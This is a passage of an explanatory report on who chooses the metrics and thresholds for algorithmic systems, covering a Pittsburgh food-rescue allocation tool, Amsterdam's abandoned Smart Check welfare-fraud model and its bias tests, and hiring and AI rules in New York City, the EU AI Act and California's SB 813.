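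Burke and colleagues give a hypothetical metric for an artist who wants to build an audience. The service counts the people outside the artist's regular audience who were recommended one of the artist's songs and played it to the end, then divides that count by the size of the regular audience. An artist with 200 regular listeners who gains 30 new ones this way scores 30 / 200 = 0.15. A star with two million regular listeners and 100,000 new ones scores 0.05, despite reaching far more new people.

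Dividing by audience size makes sense for comparing established artists, but it doesn't work for beginners. An artist with one regular listener and one new listener scores 1, and an artist with no regular listeners has no score because the divisor is zero. New artists would probably notice this quickly if the service asked them to check the metric, while an engineer working with data on established artists might miss it.

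### One combined score or several

Suppose the streaming service is choosing between two versions of its recommender and has converted each party's results to a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Listeners | 90 | 80 |
| Lesser-known artists | 30 | 55 |
| Streaming service | 84 | 66 |
| Simple average | 68 | 67 |

Version A wins by one point on the simple average, but it is much worse for lesser-known artists. Someone who saw only the averages would think the versions were almost equally good for everybody. If the artists' score counted double, version B would win 64 to 58.5.

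Converting the results to a common scale also affects the outcome. Listeners' results might be measured in songs played to the end, and the service's in dollars of revenue. If an extra million dollars adds ten points instead of five, revenue has twice the influence on the average, even if the official weights are equal. A Borda count avoids this problem because it uses only rankings. But it would also ignore the size of the artists' loss, so version A would win by two parties to one.

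Separate scores show the artists' loss, but they don't determine which version to use, since neither is better for every party. At a streaming service, the company will normally decide, and it may give its own revenue a large weight without telling anyone. Burke and colleagues note that Spotify tells users that commercial considerations may influence recommendations, and that such openness is rare in the industry.

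Another option is to make some metrics minimum requirements. If every party had to score at least 40, version A would fail however much listeners liked it. This keeps one party's losses from being offset by others' gains, but it matters how high the minimum is and who sets it. In a simulation by Burke and colleagues, a service picks the most profitable items from those whose predicted ratings exceed a minimum. The minimum was set at 4.5 because that produced the most profit, so a rule that appears to protect users can serve the company's interests.

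It is probably best to publish each party's results alongside the combined score, and to fix the weights and any minimums before the test. The Pittsburgh tool partly did this by showing dispatchers how each group had ranked an organisation. But the top twelve organisations often included none of the groups' first choices, and seven participants asked to see those too.

### Small groups, absent people and tactical votes

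With so few participants, replacing one employee could affect where the food goes. Each of the three employees controlled 15% of the vote, more than all six donors combined. The participants were also unrepresentative in some ways. All but one were white, which Lee and colleagues say reflects the charity's volunteers and non-profit staff in Pittsburgh. Volunteering also requires a car and free time. Organisations not on the charity's contact list could not take part, although their clients might have been among those most in need. Lee and colleagues planned to recruit more people from minorities and to include clients in a later version.

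People can also vote tactically. In the Borda example with the published weights, the recipient organisations could rank the nearby pantry last even though it was their second choice. The nearby pantry would lose 24 points and finish with 103, so the distant pantry would win with 108. Lee and colleagues consider this kind of manipulation virtually impossible in their system, because participants train a model that will rank recipients for many donations they can't foresee. Their argument is convincing for any single donation, but less so for a general bias. A pantry director knows how many clients the pantry serves and how poor the neighbourhood is, and could train a model that favours organisations like it. One pantry, with about three votes in 100, would gain little, but a group of similar pantries might gain more.

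A streaming service would face more pressure of this kind, because artists have money at stake and can change what they upload. Burke and colleagues say that how to share results with artists without helping them game the system is an open research question. If a service keeps its metrics secret to prevent gaming, honest artists can't check them either.

Opinions and circumstances change. One volunteer was at first inconsistent about the size of organisations, then decided while writing rules that size shouldn't matter. The charity has changed too. The 2018 test had 380 eligible recipients, while *RescueLens* (Raman, Tang and colleagues, 2025) quotes an organiser who spoke of 800 recipients and 500 donors. Lee and colleagues suggested letting people join or update their models at any time, which would help if participants kept doing it. Someone would also have to decide when to remove the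 models of people who had left.

### What became of the system

Lee and colleagues connected their tool to the software 412 Food Rescue used to manage its contacts, and said they would test it in the field next. There seems to be no published account of such a trial, or of the charity using the algorithm for its daily matching.

*A Deployment Study of a Data-Driven Volunteer Engagement System for Food Security* covers another algorithm the charity has adopted, which helps it engage volunteers. Since May 2025 the charity has also used RescueLens, in which a language model sorts volunteers' comments and suggests which donors and recipients the staff should contact. Raman and colleagues found that RescueLens catches 96% of the problems volunteers report, and that 71% of the comments it flags describe a problem. Before designing it, they interviewed three of the charity's organisers about what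 they needed, but the volunteers who write the comments had no vote on how the tool sorts them.

Carnegie Mellon University's *Tech for Good* (2026) explains that Food Rescue Hero, a technology platform, grew out of the charity. Ridge, one of the platform's directors, argues in *People Over Algorithms* that people with local knowledge should remain at the centre of decisions. The Pittsburgh participants had wanted something similar when they welcomed a human dispatcher, but relying on a dispatcher's local knowledge doesn't give recipients or volunteers a vote.

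*The Right to AI* (2025) cites WeBuildAI as evidence that participation can bring an algorithm's results closer to local values. It also warns that people tire of repeated consultations that produce nothing tangible.

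## Amsterdam's welfare check and the council that wanted it stopped

The Pittsburgh charity had already decided to build an algorithm when it let its stakeholders vote on how to share out the food. Amsterdam had likewise begun work on an algorithm for checking welfare applications when it consulted a council that represented benefit recipients, and the council told the city to stop.

A caseworker in Amsterdam reviews every welfare application and can pass suspicious ones to investigators, who may demand bank statements, summon the applicant to city hall or visit their home unannounced. An investigation can delay the payment. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. When officials began designing a replacement for the caseworker's first check in 2019, they wanted to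 investigate fewer people. They also wanted to avoid repeating a national scandal. The Dutch government had used an algorithm that profiled parents for risk, and had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 of them of child-benefit fraud. Most were migrants or migrants' children, and the government resigned over the affair in 2021.

### The model and its aims

The city's system, Smart Check, gave each application a risk score based on 15 data points, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses on file. A score above 0.56 marked the application as "investigation-worthy". The designers left out gender and nationality, and tried to avoid details such as postcodes that can stand in for ethnic background. They also chose a type of model that is easier for staff to inspect than most.

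Smart Check learned from 3,400 past investigations, so if caseworkers had made more mistakes about one ethnic group, the model could learn those mistakes. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* adds that the labels depended partly on subjective judgement. More than half of the training cases were labelled as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of all beneficiaries, so problems were far more common in the training data than in the beneficiary population.

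In its internal documents, the city set several aims: investigate fewer applicants, reject a higher share of those investigated, avoid bias against vulnerable groups and outperform the caseworkers. In one document, it projected that the model would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people from facing debt collection, since people who receive benefits wrongly may have to repay them. These aims suggest metrics, but the published accounts mention no threshold, such as how large a gap between groups the city would tolerate. This mattered when the city had to decide whether Smart Check had passed.

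### Who wanted what

| Party | Position on Smart Check | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare department | Wanted fewer wrongful investigations, more justified ones and less bias | Built and tested it, and chose the metrics |
| Data protection officer, Personal Data Commission, Deloitte | Approved it | Advice |
| Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate and researcher | Wanted it stopped | Advice |
| Participation Council | Wanted it stopped | Advice |
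| Elected city council | Some members wanted a debate about profiling | Could question the city's executive, but learned of the pilot only in the month set for its launch |
| Rutger Groot Wassink, alderman for social affairs | Allowed the pilot, then ended it | Could stop it |

The Participation Council had up to 15 members, including benefit recipients and people from interest groups. City employees presented the plan to the council in the autumn of 2021. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member who had campaigned for women on welfare since the 1970s, recalled wanting to know whether the system was to her advantage or disadvantage. The members were still not persuaded after two more meetings, and in March 2022 they advised the city to stop the experiment.

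Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, records three objections. The members considered it discriminatory to treat age as a sign of possible fraud. They thought it was disproportionate to process so much personal data to find a small percentage of irregular applications. They also objected to the city using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

At the time, the city did not follow the advice to stop. In response to the first objection, the team removed age and other variables that could introduce bias, and cut the number of data points. In response to the second, it took more care to show that it was using personal data responsibly, but every application would still go through the model. The city became more open about Smart Check, listing it in a public register of algorithms and telling applicants about it on the application form, but it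 gave elected councillors little control. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green Party councillor, felt that the city council was "being informed" rather than asked to vote.

The Participation Council based its argument about proportionality on a figure of about 3% for fraudulent applications. At that rate, about 47 of the 1,582 applications that Smart Check later scored would have been fraudulent. Smart Check flagged 408, so at least 361 of the flagged applications would not have been fraudulent, even if it had caught every case of fraud. The city could reply that it was also looking for honest mistakes, which can leave people in debt. The two sides could therefore agree on the numbers but disagree about whether the goal justified scoring everyone.

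Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the members would ever have approved, saying there was "too much emotion in that group". Some of them may have been impossible to persuade, but that doesn't make their reasons bad. Their opposition wasn't unusual either. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes research into what benefit recipients think of AI in welfare decisions, with Smart Check as an example. A hypothetical right of appeal raised recipients' trust only slightly and did not change their fundamental rejection of such systems.

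### Four ways to count a wrongful flag

To test for bias, the city had to choose a definition of fairness. Lighthouse Reports, a newsroom that obtained the model and had the city run tests on its data, worked out four definitions for the original version:

| Metric | Question | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | What share of the group did the model flag? | 34.6% | 53.0% |
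| False discovery rate | What share of its flags in the group were wrong? | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive share | What share of the whole group did it flag wrongly? | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | What share did it flag among people who did not warrant investigation? | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by three of these metrics, but treated Dutch applicants worse by the false discovery rate. The department wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly because they harm the people investigated, so it chose the false positive share. It rejected the false discovery rate as too narrowly focused on efficiency. Northpointe had defended COMPAS with the complement of that rate, so Amsterdam roughly sided with Northpointe's critics.

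However, the city's metric can miss unequal treatment of applicants who have done nothing wrong. The figures imply that 53% of the Dutch applicants and 40% of the non-Dutch ones did not warrant investigation. If the model wrongly flagged 14% of all applicants in each group, it would pass the city's test, but a Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate would have a 26% chance of being flagged and a non-Dutch one a 35% chance. The false positive rate would have revealed that difference. The department showed the Participation Council its bias analysis, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that members had a say in the metric.

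### Reweighting the training data

In May 2022 the team ran the first model on applications from the previous year. Experts then re-examined the ones it flagged, without any consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The team also checked the caseworkers' own record, which organisations rarely do before they introduce such a system. The caseworkers were biased too, but they more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

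The team tried to correct the model by reweighting its training data, which means changing how much each past case counts without changing the case itself. Suppose investigators had found problems with 40 of the 100 Western applicants in the data and 60 of the 100 non-Western applicants.

| Past cases | Number | Weight of each | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, investigation-worthy | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
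| Western, not worthy | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, investigation-worthy | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, not worthy | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |

With these invented weights, problems look equally common in both groups, so using another detail, such as a history of many addresses, as a clue to nationality does less to improve the model's predictions. Amsterdam shifted its weights in the same directions.

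On the earlier applications, this nearly removed the gap between Western and non-Western nationalities. The city did not try to correct other gaps, so men were still more likely than women to be wrongly flagged. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and that gap grew. The gap in the false discovery rate between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants also grew, as expected when metrics conflict mathematically.

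De Zwart warned the city in a letter that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes. Each further correction would leave smaller groups to check. De Koning took the reweighted results as permission to continue. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved a closer look.

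### The live pilot

Smart Check began scoring new applications in April 2023. The pilot ran until July according to *Researchworthiness*, the system's official entry in the Algorithm Register, though other accounts say August. *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG* (Çapkurt, 2025), a legal analysis of risk profiling, reports that applicants could opt out but nobody did. This is weak evidence of consent, because someone who needs the money may fear that opting out will look suspicious.

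The model flagged 26% of the applications it scored. An employee then worked through a six-question checklist before deciding whether to send a flagged application to an enforcement specialist, and another employee made the final decision on the benefit. A flag could therefore lead to an investigation but could not by itself cause anyone to be denied benefits.

The bias changed direction again:

| Comparison | Caseworkers wrongly flagged more often | First model wrongly flagged more often | Reweighted model, earlier applications | Reweighted model, live pilot |
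|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch and non-Dutch | Dutch | Non-Dutch, by 30% | About equal | Dutch |
| Women and men | Women | Men, by 14% | Men | Women, by 22% |
| Parents and others | Not examined | Parents | Parents, by more | Parents |

The figures for parents come from Lighthouse's analysis. A city spokesperson confirmed that the city's own bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children.

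The pilot was small, so some of these gaps may be due to chance. If half of the 408 flags were wrong and equal numbers of men and women applied, a 22% gap would mean about 112 wrongful flags for women and 92 for men. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than one time in ten. This may partly explain why Openresearch.amsterdam calls the city's bias analysis inconclusive. The pilot was also too small to show that the model was fair.

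The accounts also differ on whether Smart Check worked. Lighthouse found that it mostly led to more investigations, and that its chance of finding an application worth investigating barely differed from the caseworkers'. According to Çapkurt, the city's evaluation concluded that the model was better at selecting such applications than the manual process, and Openresearch.amsterdam reports fewer false positives. Lighthouse notes that the model had fully replaced the old screening during the pilot, so the city could not compare it with caseworkers on the same applications. A trial that sent half the applications to caseworkers alone would have given a much clearer answer.

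Lighthouse thinks the threshold of 0.56 was too low for ordinary applicants, who had fewer problems than the people in the training data. The city could easily have raised the threshold and flagged fewer people. It is less clear what would have fixed the reversed bias, because the correction had worked on the earlier applications but not on new ones.

### How the project ended

In early November 2023, de Zwart formally recommended that the city end the project. He argued that Smart Check carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment, and that the city had not shown enough need for the system to justify that risk. Members of the project team wanted to keep testing and refining the model for perhaps another 12 months. In late November, Groot Wassink told the city council he had decided to stop the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot that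 showed enormous bias, and that other parties would have been right to criticise him. The councillors discussed the evaluation in early 2024, held a technical session on it and agreed with his decision on April 17. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on Deloitte.

The official reason was that the city could not rule out bias "with certainty". Çapkurt, who is also vice-chair of the Personal Data Commission that approved the project, objects that nobody can rule it out with certainty. Çapkurt thinks the real question is how much bias is acceptable and how to minimise the undesirable kinds. The criticism is fair, because without an agreed threshold the city ended up demanding proof of no bias at all, a standard its own caseworkers had already failed to meet.

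Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, also complained that stopping the pilot meant returning to a process that the city's own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. Van der Vliet agreed that the existing process discriminated and added that the Participation Council had always said so.

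### Improving a system and refusing it

The team mostly asked how to make Smart Check fair, which led it to choices about variables, metrics and weights, while the Participation Council mostly asked whether the city should score welfare applicants at all. The team could answer much of its question through testing, but even a model with no gaps between groups would still have processed every applicant's data to find a few irregular claims.

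Work on the first question can crowd out the second. The objection about age was specific and the team could act on it, so it became a design change. The advice to stop fitted no item on the team's list of improvements. The city ran bias tests and a human-rights assessment and consulted several outside bodies, yet IJmker worried that all these protocols obscured political questions such as what kind of profiling is justified. Amsterdam's audit office reached a similar conclusion in 2023. Bagchi (2025), in *Naleving van de AVG omtrent algoritmen bij de tien grootste gemeenten*, reports its finding that the city's leaders were not making the difficult decisions about whether to use certain algorithms, although these were political choices. Smart Check had prompted that finding. (Bagchi wrote for Bits of Freedom, a digital-rights group that de Zwart once led, but the finding is the audit office's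 own.)

Openresearch.amsterdam says that citizen participation played a "crucial role" in developing Smart Check. That is true of the variables, but the Participation Council was only consulted on whether to stop the project. The alderman who had the authority to decide stopped it 20 months after the council gave its advice, when he had the pilot's results. He shared the council's concern about discrimination, but if the results had been better, its advice would probably have changed only the variables.

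Under the all-affected principle, the Participation Council had a strong claim to be heard, but that doesn't mean it should have had a veto. Its 15 members spoke for tens of thousands of people, some of whom might have preferred a well-tested model to a caseworker who suspected them unfairly. The elected city council had the better claim to decide whether to profile applicants. In the spring of 2022, before any model had scored a live application, it could have debated the Participation Council's advice and set conditions for continuing or stopping.

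The city's defenders can point out that it did much of what critics of government algorithms ask for. It tested for bias before launch, whereas officials in Rotterdam told Lighthouse that they had never run code to test whether their fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. Amsterdam also compared the model with its own staff, gave journalists the code and abandoned the project after a short trial. De Koning described the approach as scientific and said it allowed for failure. Without these steps, outsiders would know far less about what went wrong. But they are a better defense against the charge of carelessness than against the charge that the city was solving the wrong problem.

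Recipients' advocates would have started with other problems, such as the rising cost of living, the duty to document every change in circumstances and the distrust people on welfare face. De Zwart suggested an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply. Smart Check's metrics didn't cover those people because the system scored only applicants. IJmker recalled a colleague's view that the money could have paid for more staff to contact residents in person.

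### Policy since Smart Check

When Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the city, was asked in March 2025 about using AI to evaluate welfare applicants, he answered "Niente, zero, nada." Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a draft letter from mid-2024 responding to a city council motion, describes how the city would deal with bias among its staff: a human always decides whether someone is entitled to welfare, and a second person checks the decision. The city admits in the letter that it cannot prevent bias entirely, because everyone has some.

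The letter also announces a pilot that adds random checks to those based on suspicion. This is a sensible way to look for bias, because if investigators only examine people whom caseworkers suspect, the city cannot tell how many similar problems exist among everyone else. The city has also promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but by mid-2025 it had postponed the report several times.

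At the city council's request, the executive added as a metric the share of residents who say in surveys that the welfare service treated them properly. In earlier surveys, people whose applications the city had rejected gave much lower scores for respect and trust. The new metric will provide little information about discrimination, as acknowledged in the letter, but it does reflect the experience of the people whom Smart Check would have scored.

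Bodaar's "nada" does not cover every benefit. The Algorithm Register describes an Amsterdam system for self-employed people that grants about 5% of applications without employee involvement. It compares the applicant's answers with other records, on the assumption that the applicant is telling the truth. The audit office argued that handling these applications involved profiling, which the city's executive denied. Since July 2025 the city has also used a tool to identify qualifying requests for local tax relief, though an employee makes the final decision, according to the Algorithm Register's *Discharge advice tool*. Both systems look for people to approve, unlike Smart Check, which looked for people to investigate, but their mistakes could still hurt someone.

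The Participation Council no longer exists. The executive proposed abolishing it on December 12, 2023 (Gemeente Amsterdam, *intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam*, 2024), within weeks of Groot Wassink's announcement that he was stopping Smart Check. No published source links the two events. The Participation Council's successor is also an advisory council. The executive appoints its new members, normally on the nomination of a committee half of whose members the executive chooses, and former members of the Participation Council cannot join (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025). Gemeente Amsterdam's *Wijzigingsbesluit verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet* (2025) reserves at least six of the new council's maximum of twelve seats for welfare clients or people from organisations that represent them.

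## Three laws that assign the choice of criteria

Amsterdam's welfare department chose its own definition of fairness, and no law set the largest acceptable gap between groups. Lawmakers can take such choices from the organisation that builds or runs a system. New York City's Local Law 144 prescribes a formula for testing hiring software. The European Union's AI Act states broad goals and leaves the details to a committee that writes technical standards. California's SB 813, which became law in September 2026, lets approved private evaluators propose their own metrics.

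### New York City's impact ratio

New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which covers software that scores or screens people for jobs and promotions, since July 2023. Employers that use such software must commission an independent bias audit every year, post the results publicly and notify candidates of its use, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

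The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection wrote the rules that set the metric, the impact ratio. An auditor calculates each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants whom the software puts through, and divides it by the highest group's rate.

Suppose the warehouse company's software forwards 300 of 1,000 applicants, who for simplicity belong to four groups of equal size.

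| Group | Applicants | Forwarded | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 250 | 75 | 30% | 0.83 |
| White women | 250 | 90 | 36% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 250 | 90 | 36% | 1.00 |
| Black women | 250 | 45 | 18% | 0.50 |

If the auditor looked only at sex, women would have a selection rate of 27% and men 33%, a ratio of 0.82. Looking only at race would give the same figures, with 27% for black applicants and 33% for white applicants. Both ratios exceed the 80% benchmark that American regulators often use, yet black women are selected half as often as white women or black men. The published results would show this disparity because the city's rules require the auditor to report combinations of sex and race as well as each separately.

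Some software scores applicants for recruiters but rejects nobody. The auditor then compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. This can hide a gap among the highest scorers. If 56% of white women and 42% of black women score above the median, the ratio is 0.75. But if recruiters have time to read only the 120 highest-scoring applications, and 40 of these are from white women and 10 from black women, the ratio of black women to white women among the applicants they consider is 0.25.

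The impact ratio doesn't measure whether the software picks suitable people, so a lottery would score close to 1.00 for every large group. The ratio is a version of demographic parity, the fairness metric that none of the 26 participants in the main loan experiment chose. But it has a practical advantage, because employers can calculate it without knowing whether the people they rejected would have done the job well.

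Local Law 144 also sets no threshold, so it allows an employer to publish a ratio of 0.50 and keep using the software, although other laws still forbid discrimination. The city therefore set only part of the success criterion, the metric, and left readers of the published table to decide how bad a result is. Rejected applicants can do little with that judgement except complain or sue.

The audit covers sex and race or ethnicity but not age or disability, so a tool could reject nearly everyone over 55 without affecting the published figures. Auditors may leave a group out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, or fewer than 20 of the warehouse company's 1,000 applicants, but they have to explain the omission and still give that group's numbers. For people who don't state their sex or race, the audit gives only a count, and it excludes people who never applied.

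### Employers choose the auditor and decide whether they need one

The employer or the software vendor hires and pays the auditor. The auditor can't work for either company, have a financial interest in either, or have helped to build or use the tool. These rules exclude obvious conflicts, but an auditor who wants to be hired again still has a reason to please the client. The fixed formula reduces the risk somewhat, since two honest auditors with the same data should get the same ratios. Auditors have more discretion over which data to use.

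Employers also judge for themselves whether the law applies to them. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule human conclusions. The warehouse company's software is covered because it rejects people automatically. A company whose recruiters glance at every application could argue that the score is only one factor among many, so the law doesn't apply.

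This makes compliance hard to measure. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had student investigators search for the required documents from 391 employers, and they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. An employer with nothing on its website might be breaking the law, might use no such software, or might have decided that its software falls outside the definition. Rejected applicants and other outsiders can't tell which.

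The state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the city's enforcement in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the department's compliance reviews. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers, the comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of possible non-compliance, while the department had found one. This suggests that the department was missing a lot, but the figures don't give a rate of law-breaking, because these were only possible violations and one company could account for several.

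According to the comptroller's newsletter, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, the department had particular trouble when employers disclosed neither their use of AI nor an audit. In those cases, applicants often did not know that software had screened them. Enforcement that relies on complaints works badly then, so the department would have to look for unreported tools itself, for instance by asking vendors for customer lists.

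### The EU's standards committee

The AI Act takes nearly the opposite approach to metrics. It classes AI used for purposes such as hiring, credit scoring and decisions on public benefits as high-risk. Developers of these systems must manage risks, use suitable data, allow for human oversight and achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The Act does not specify what level is appropriate for software that screens applicants, or which errors should count.

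The European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to supply the detail. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, is writing standards on subjects such as risk management, data quality and bias. Once the Commission approves a standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a developer who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers. The standards are voluntary, but a developer who doesn't follow them must show compliance another way, which takes more work and carries more legal risk. Most developers will therefore probably follow them.

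National standards bodies send delegations to JTC 21 and vote on the finished texts. Experts nominated by those bodies draft the texts, usually on their employers' time. European associations that represent consumers, trade unions, environmental groups and small businesses can attend and comment, but cannot vote on whether to adopt a standard.

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying, argued in *Bias Baked In* (2025) that industry dominates the committee. It classed more than half of the 143 members it counted as representatives of companies or consultancies, and a far smaller share as representatives of civil-society groups. A headcount is an imperfect measure of influence, since a few well-prepared people can shape a text, but a large company can send someone to every meeting for years, while a charity may have one person covering all of digital policy. Michael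 Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius had raised a more basic objection in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), that the Act hands value-laden decisions to private bodies with little experience of fundamental rights. For example, how much unequal treatment to accept in hiring is a political question, even if it appears in a technical document.

Defenders of the system reply that people who build AI know what can be tested, and that a standard written without them might demand things that can't be done. Committees also work by consensus, which makes it harder for one company to impose its preferences. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard that falls short of the law, and it can write "common specifications" itself if the committee fails to deliver. These safeguards protect against a standard that is plainly too weak. They help less with choices that look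 reasonable but favour developers, such as testing for bias with one convenient metric, because the Commission would need expertise and patience to reopen them.

A single set of standards also has to cover everything from exam marking to credit scoring, so it is unlikely to specify how many suitable applicants a hiring tool may reject. It will more likely require developers to choose metrics and thresholds suited to the intended use, justify them and keep records. The developer would then still set the threshold. For most high-risk uses, including hiring, the developer also assesses its own system before selling it. Authorities can inspect that assessment later and order a dangerous system off the market.

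### Assessing the effect on fundamental rights

The Act requires some deployers to identify the people a system will affect. Before first using a high-risk system, most public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance must complete a fundamental-rights impact assessment. They describe how and how often they will use the system, which groups it is likely to affect, how it could harm them, how people will oversee it, and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. They then notify the national authority of the results.

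Amsterdam would have had to do this for Smart Check, but the warehouse company would not, because it is a private employer and provides no public service. The company must tell applicants that it uses the system, and applicants it rejected with the system's help can ask for an explanation of the system's role. But the company does not have to write down in advance who might be harmed by the system's mistakes.

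The European Parliament's 2023 version of the bill would have required deployers to involve representatives of affected groups in these assessments as far as possible, and to allow six weeks for their replies. The final Act dropped that duty. Under an explanatory passage in the Act, deployers could involve such representatives where appropriate, but this creates no obligation. A city could therefore complete an assessment without consulting the people affected. Even Parliament's version would only have guaranteed a consultation of the kind Amsterdam held anyway.

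None of this applies to high-risk systems yet. It was due to apply on August 2, 2026, but the standards were late, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay. In May 2026, negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and public benefits, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The delay also covers the duty to assess effects on rights. A committee's slow progress has therefore postponed protection for job applicants and benefit claimants by 16 months. The Act's drafters may have underestimated this risk when they left the details to others.

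### California's first plan: certification in return for legal protection

California's SB 813 began in March 2025 as a proposal for private certification. The state attorney general would have designated "multistakeholder regulatory organizations", each with its own plan for testing AI and certifying developers who took enough care. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the Democrat who wrote the bill, described these as nonprofit panels of experts whose standards would be public and voluntary.

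In return for joining, developers could use a system's certificate as a defence against paying damages if the system injured someone, unless the misconduct was intentional. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025), an analysis for the senators who first considered the bill, questioned this protection, pointing out that the risk of being sued gives people a reason to be careful and that immunity leaves victims to bear losses they did not cause.

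The analysis also found weak checks on the certifiers. The attorney general could approve or reject a certifier's plan but could not change it. Applicants had to be independent of the AI industry, but the bill set no test of independence and let each organisation audit its own independence. Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored the bill, told the committee that probably only a handful of organisations had the expertise to qualify, and named itself as one. A prospective certifier therefore helped to write the rules for choosing certifiers, though that doesn't make the idea bad.

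Business groups and the Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members represent people suing companies, both opposed the bill. A later draft weakened the protection so that courts would presume the developer of a certified system had taken reasonable care, but the injured person could try to prove otherwise. The bill still stalled that year. Axios' *Bill spotlight* reported in October 2025 that Fathom would try again in California and other states with a different form of legal protection. Fathom's co-founder, Andrew Freedman, argued that certifying bodies for AI safety would appear whatever legislatures did, and would work better if lawmakers set specific targets for them.

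### The commission that disappeared

The January 2026 version removed the legal shield. A new state commission would designate the certifiers, now called independent verification organisations. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), opponents still included the trade association TechNet and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. TechNet complained that the plan lacked clear incentives to take part, which was a fair point without the shield.

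In June the bill gave the commission much more to do. It would write the standards itself, in two tiers. A minimum standard would establish whether a system met the requirements of state law, and an advanced one would identify systems that went well beyond them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) lists the seven members:

- one from an AI business with more than 100 workers
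- one from an AI business with fewer than 100 workers
- an academic who studies AI safety
- someone to represent civil society, such as consumer groups
- someone to represent workers' legal and economic interests
- the president of the state accountancy board, or a delegate
- the attorney general, or a delegate

The governor would have appointed the first five. Encode, an AI policy group, objected that this gave one branch of government too much influence, and the committee's amendments let the legislature choose the members representing civil society and workers. The amendments also replaced the head of the accountancy board with a practising accountant. Of all the drafts, this one came closest to giving affected people decision authority, since their representatives would have voted on what counted as safe.

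The California Chamber of Commerce doubted that seven people could know enough to judge standards for health care, banking, transport and every other field that uses AI, and noted that established standards bodies bring together thousands of specialists. It also asked whether the commission would have to follow the state's normal rule-making procedure, which lets the public comment on a draft rule and challenge the result in court. The question about procedure was a good one, and the committee suggested in its analysis that the author might tie the standards to that procedure. The objection about expertise is weaker, because a commission can take technical advice from working groups, as legislatures and courts do, and its members would mostly have been choosing between options that specialists had prepared.

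Legislators removed the commission from the bill before the Assembly passed it by 67 votes to 6 on August 30 and the Senate agreed by 39 to 0, as LegiScan's *CA SB813* records. They gave its tasks to the Government Operations Agency, an existing state agency, except for writing state safety standards, which they dropped.

| Draft | Who would write the standards | Place of workers and consumer groups | Effect in court |
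|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Private certifiers | No guaranteed role | A defence against liability for certified systems |
| Later in 2025 | Private certifiers, under minimum requirements from the attorney general | Could give input on those requirements as stakeholders | Presumption that the developer took reasonable care |
| January 2026 | Verification organisations, designated by a commission | Could comment on the commission's findings | None |
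| July 2026, with the committee's amendments | The seven-member commission | One seat each | An audit is relevant but not decisive |
| Law signed in September 2026 | Verification organisations propose their own methods | Consulted "as appropriate" | An audit is relevant but not decisive |

### What the final law says

The agency has until January 1, 2028 to decide how organisations apply and what qualifies them. Under the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an applicant must submit the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methodologies it proposes to use. The agency considers the applicant's expertise, its independence and how it identifies metrics for a given risk, and can later suspend or remove the organisation. The law doesn't tell the agency to choose the metrics or set a pass mark.

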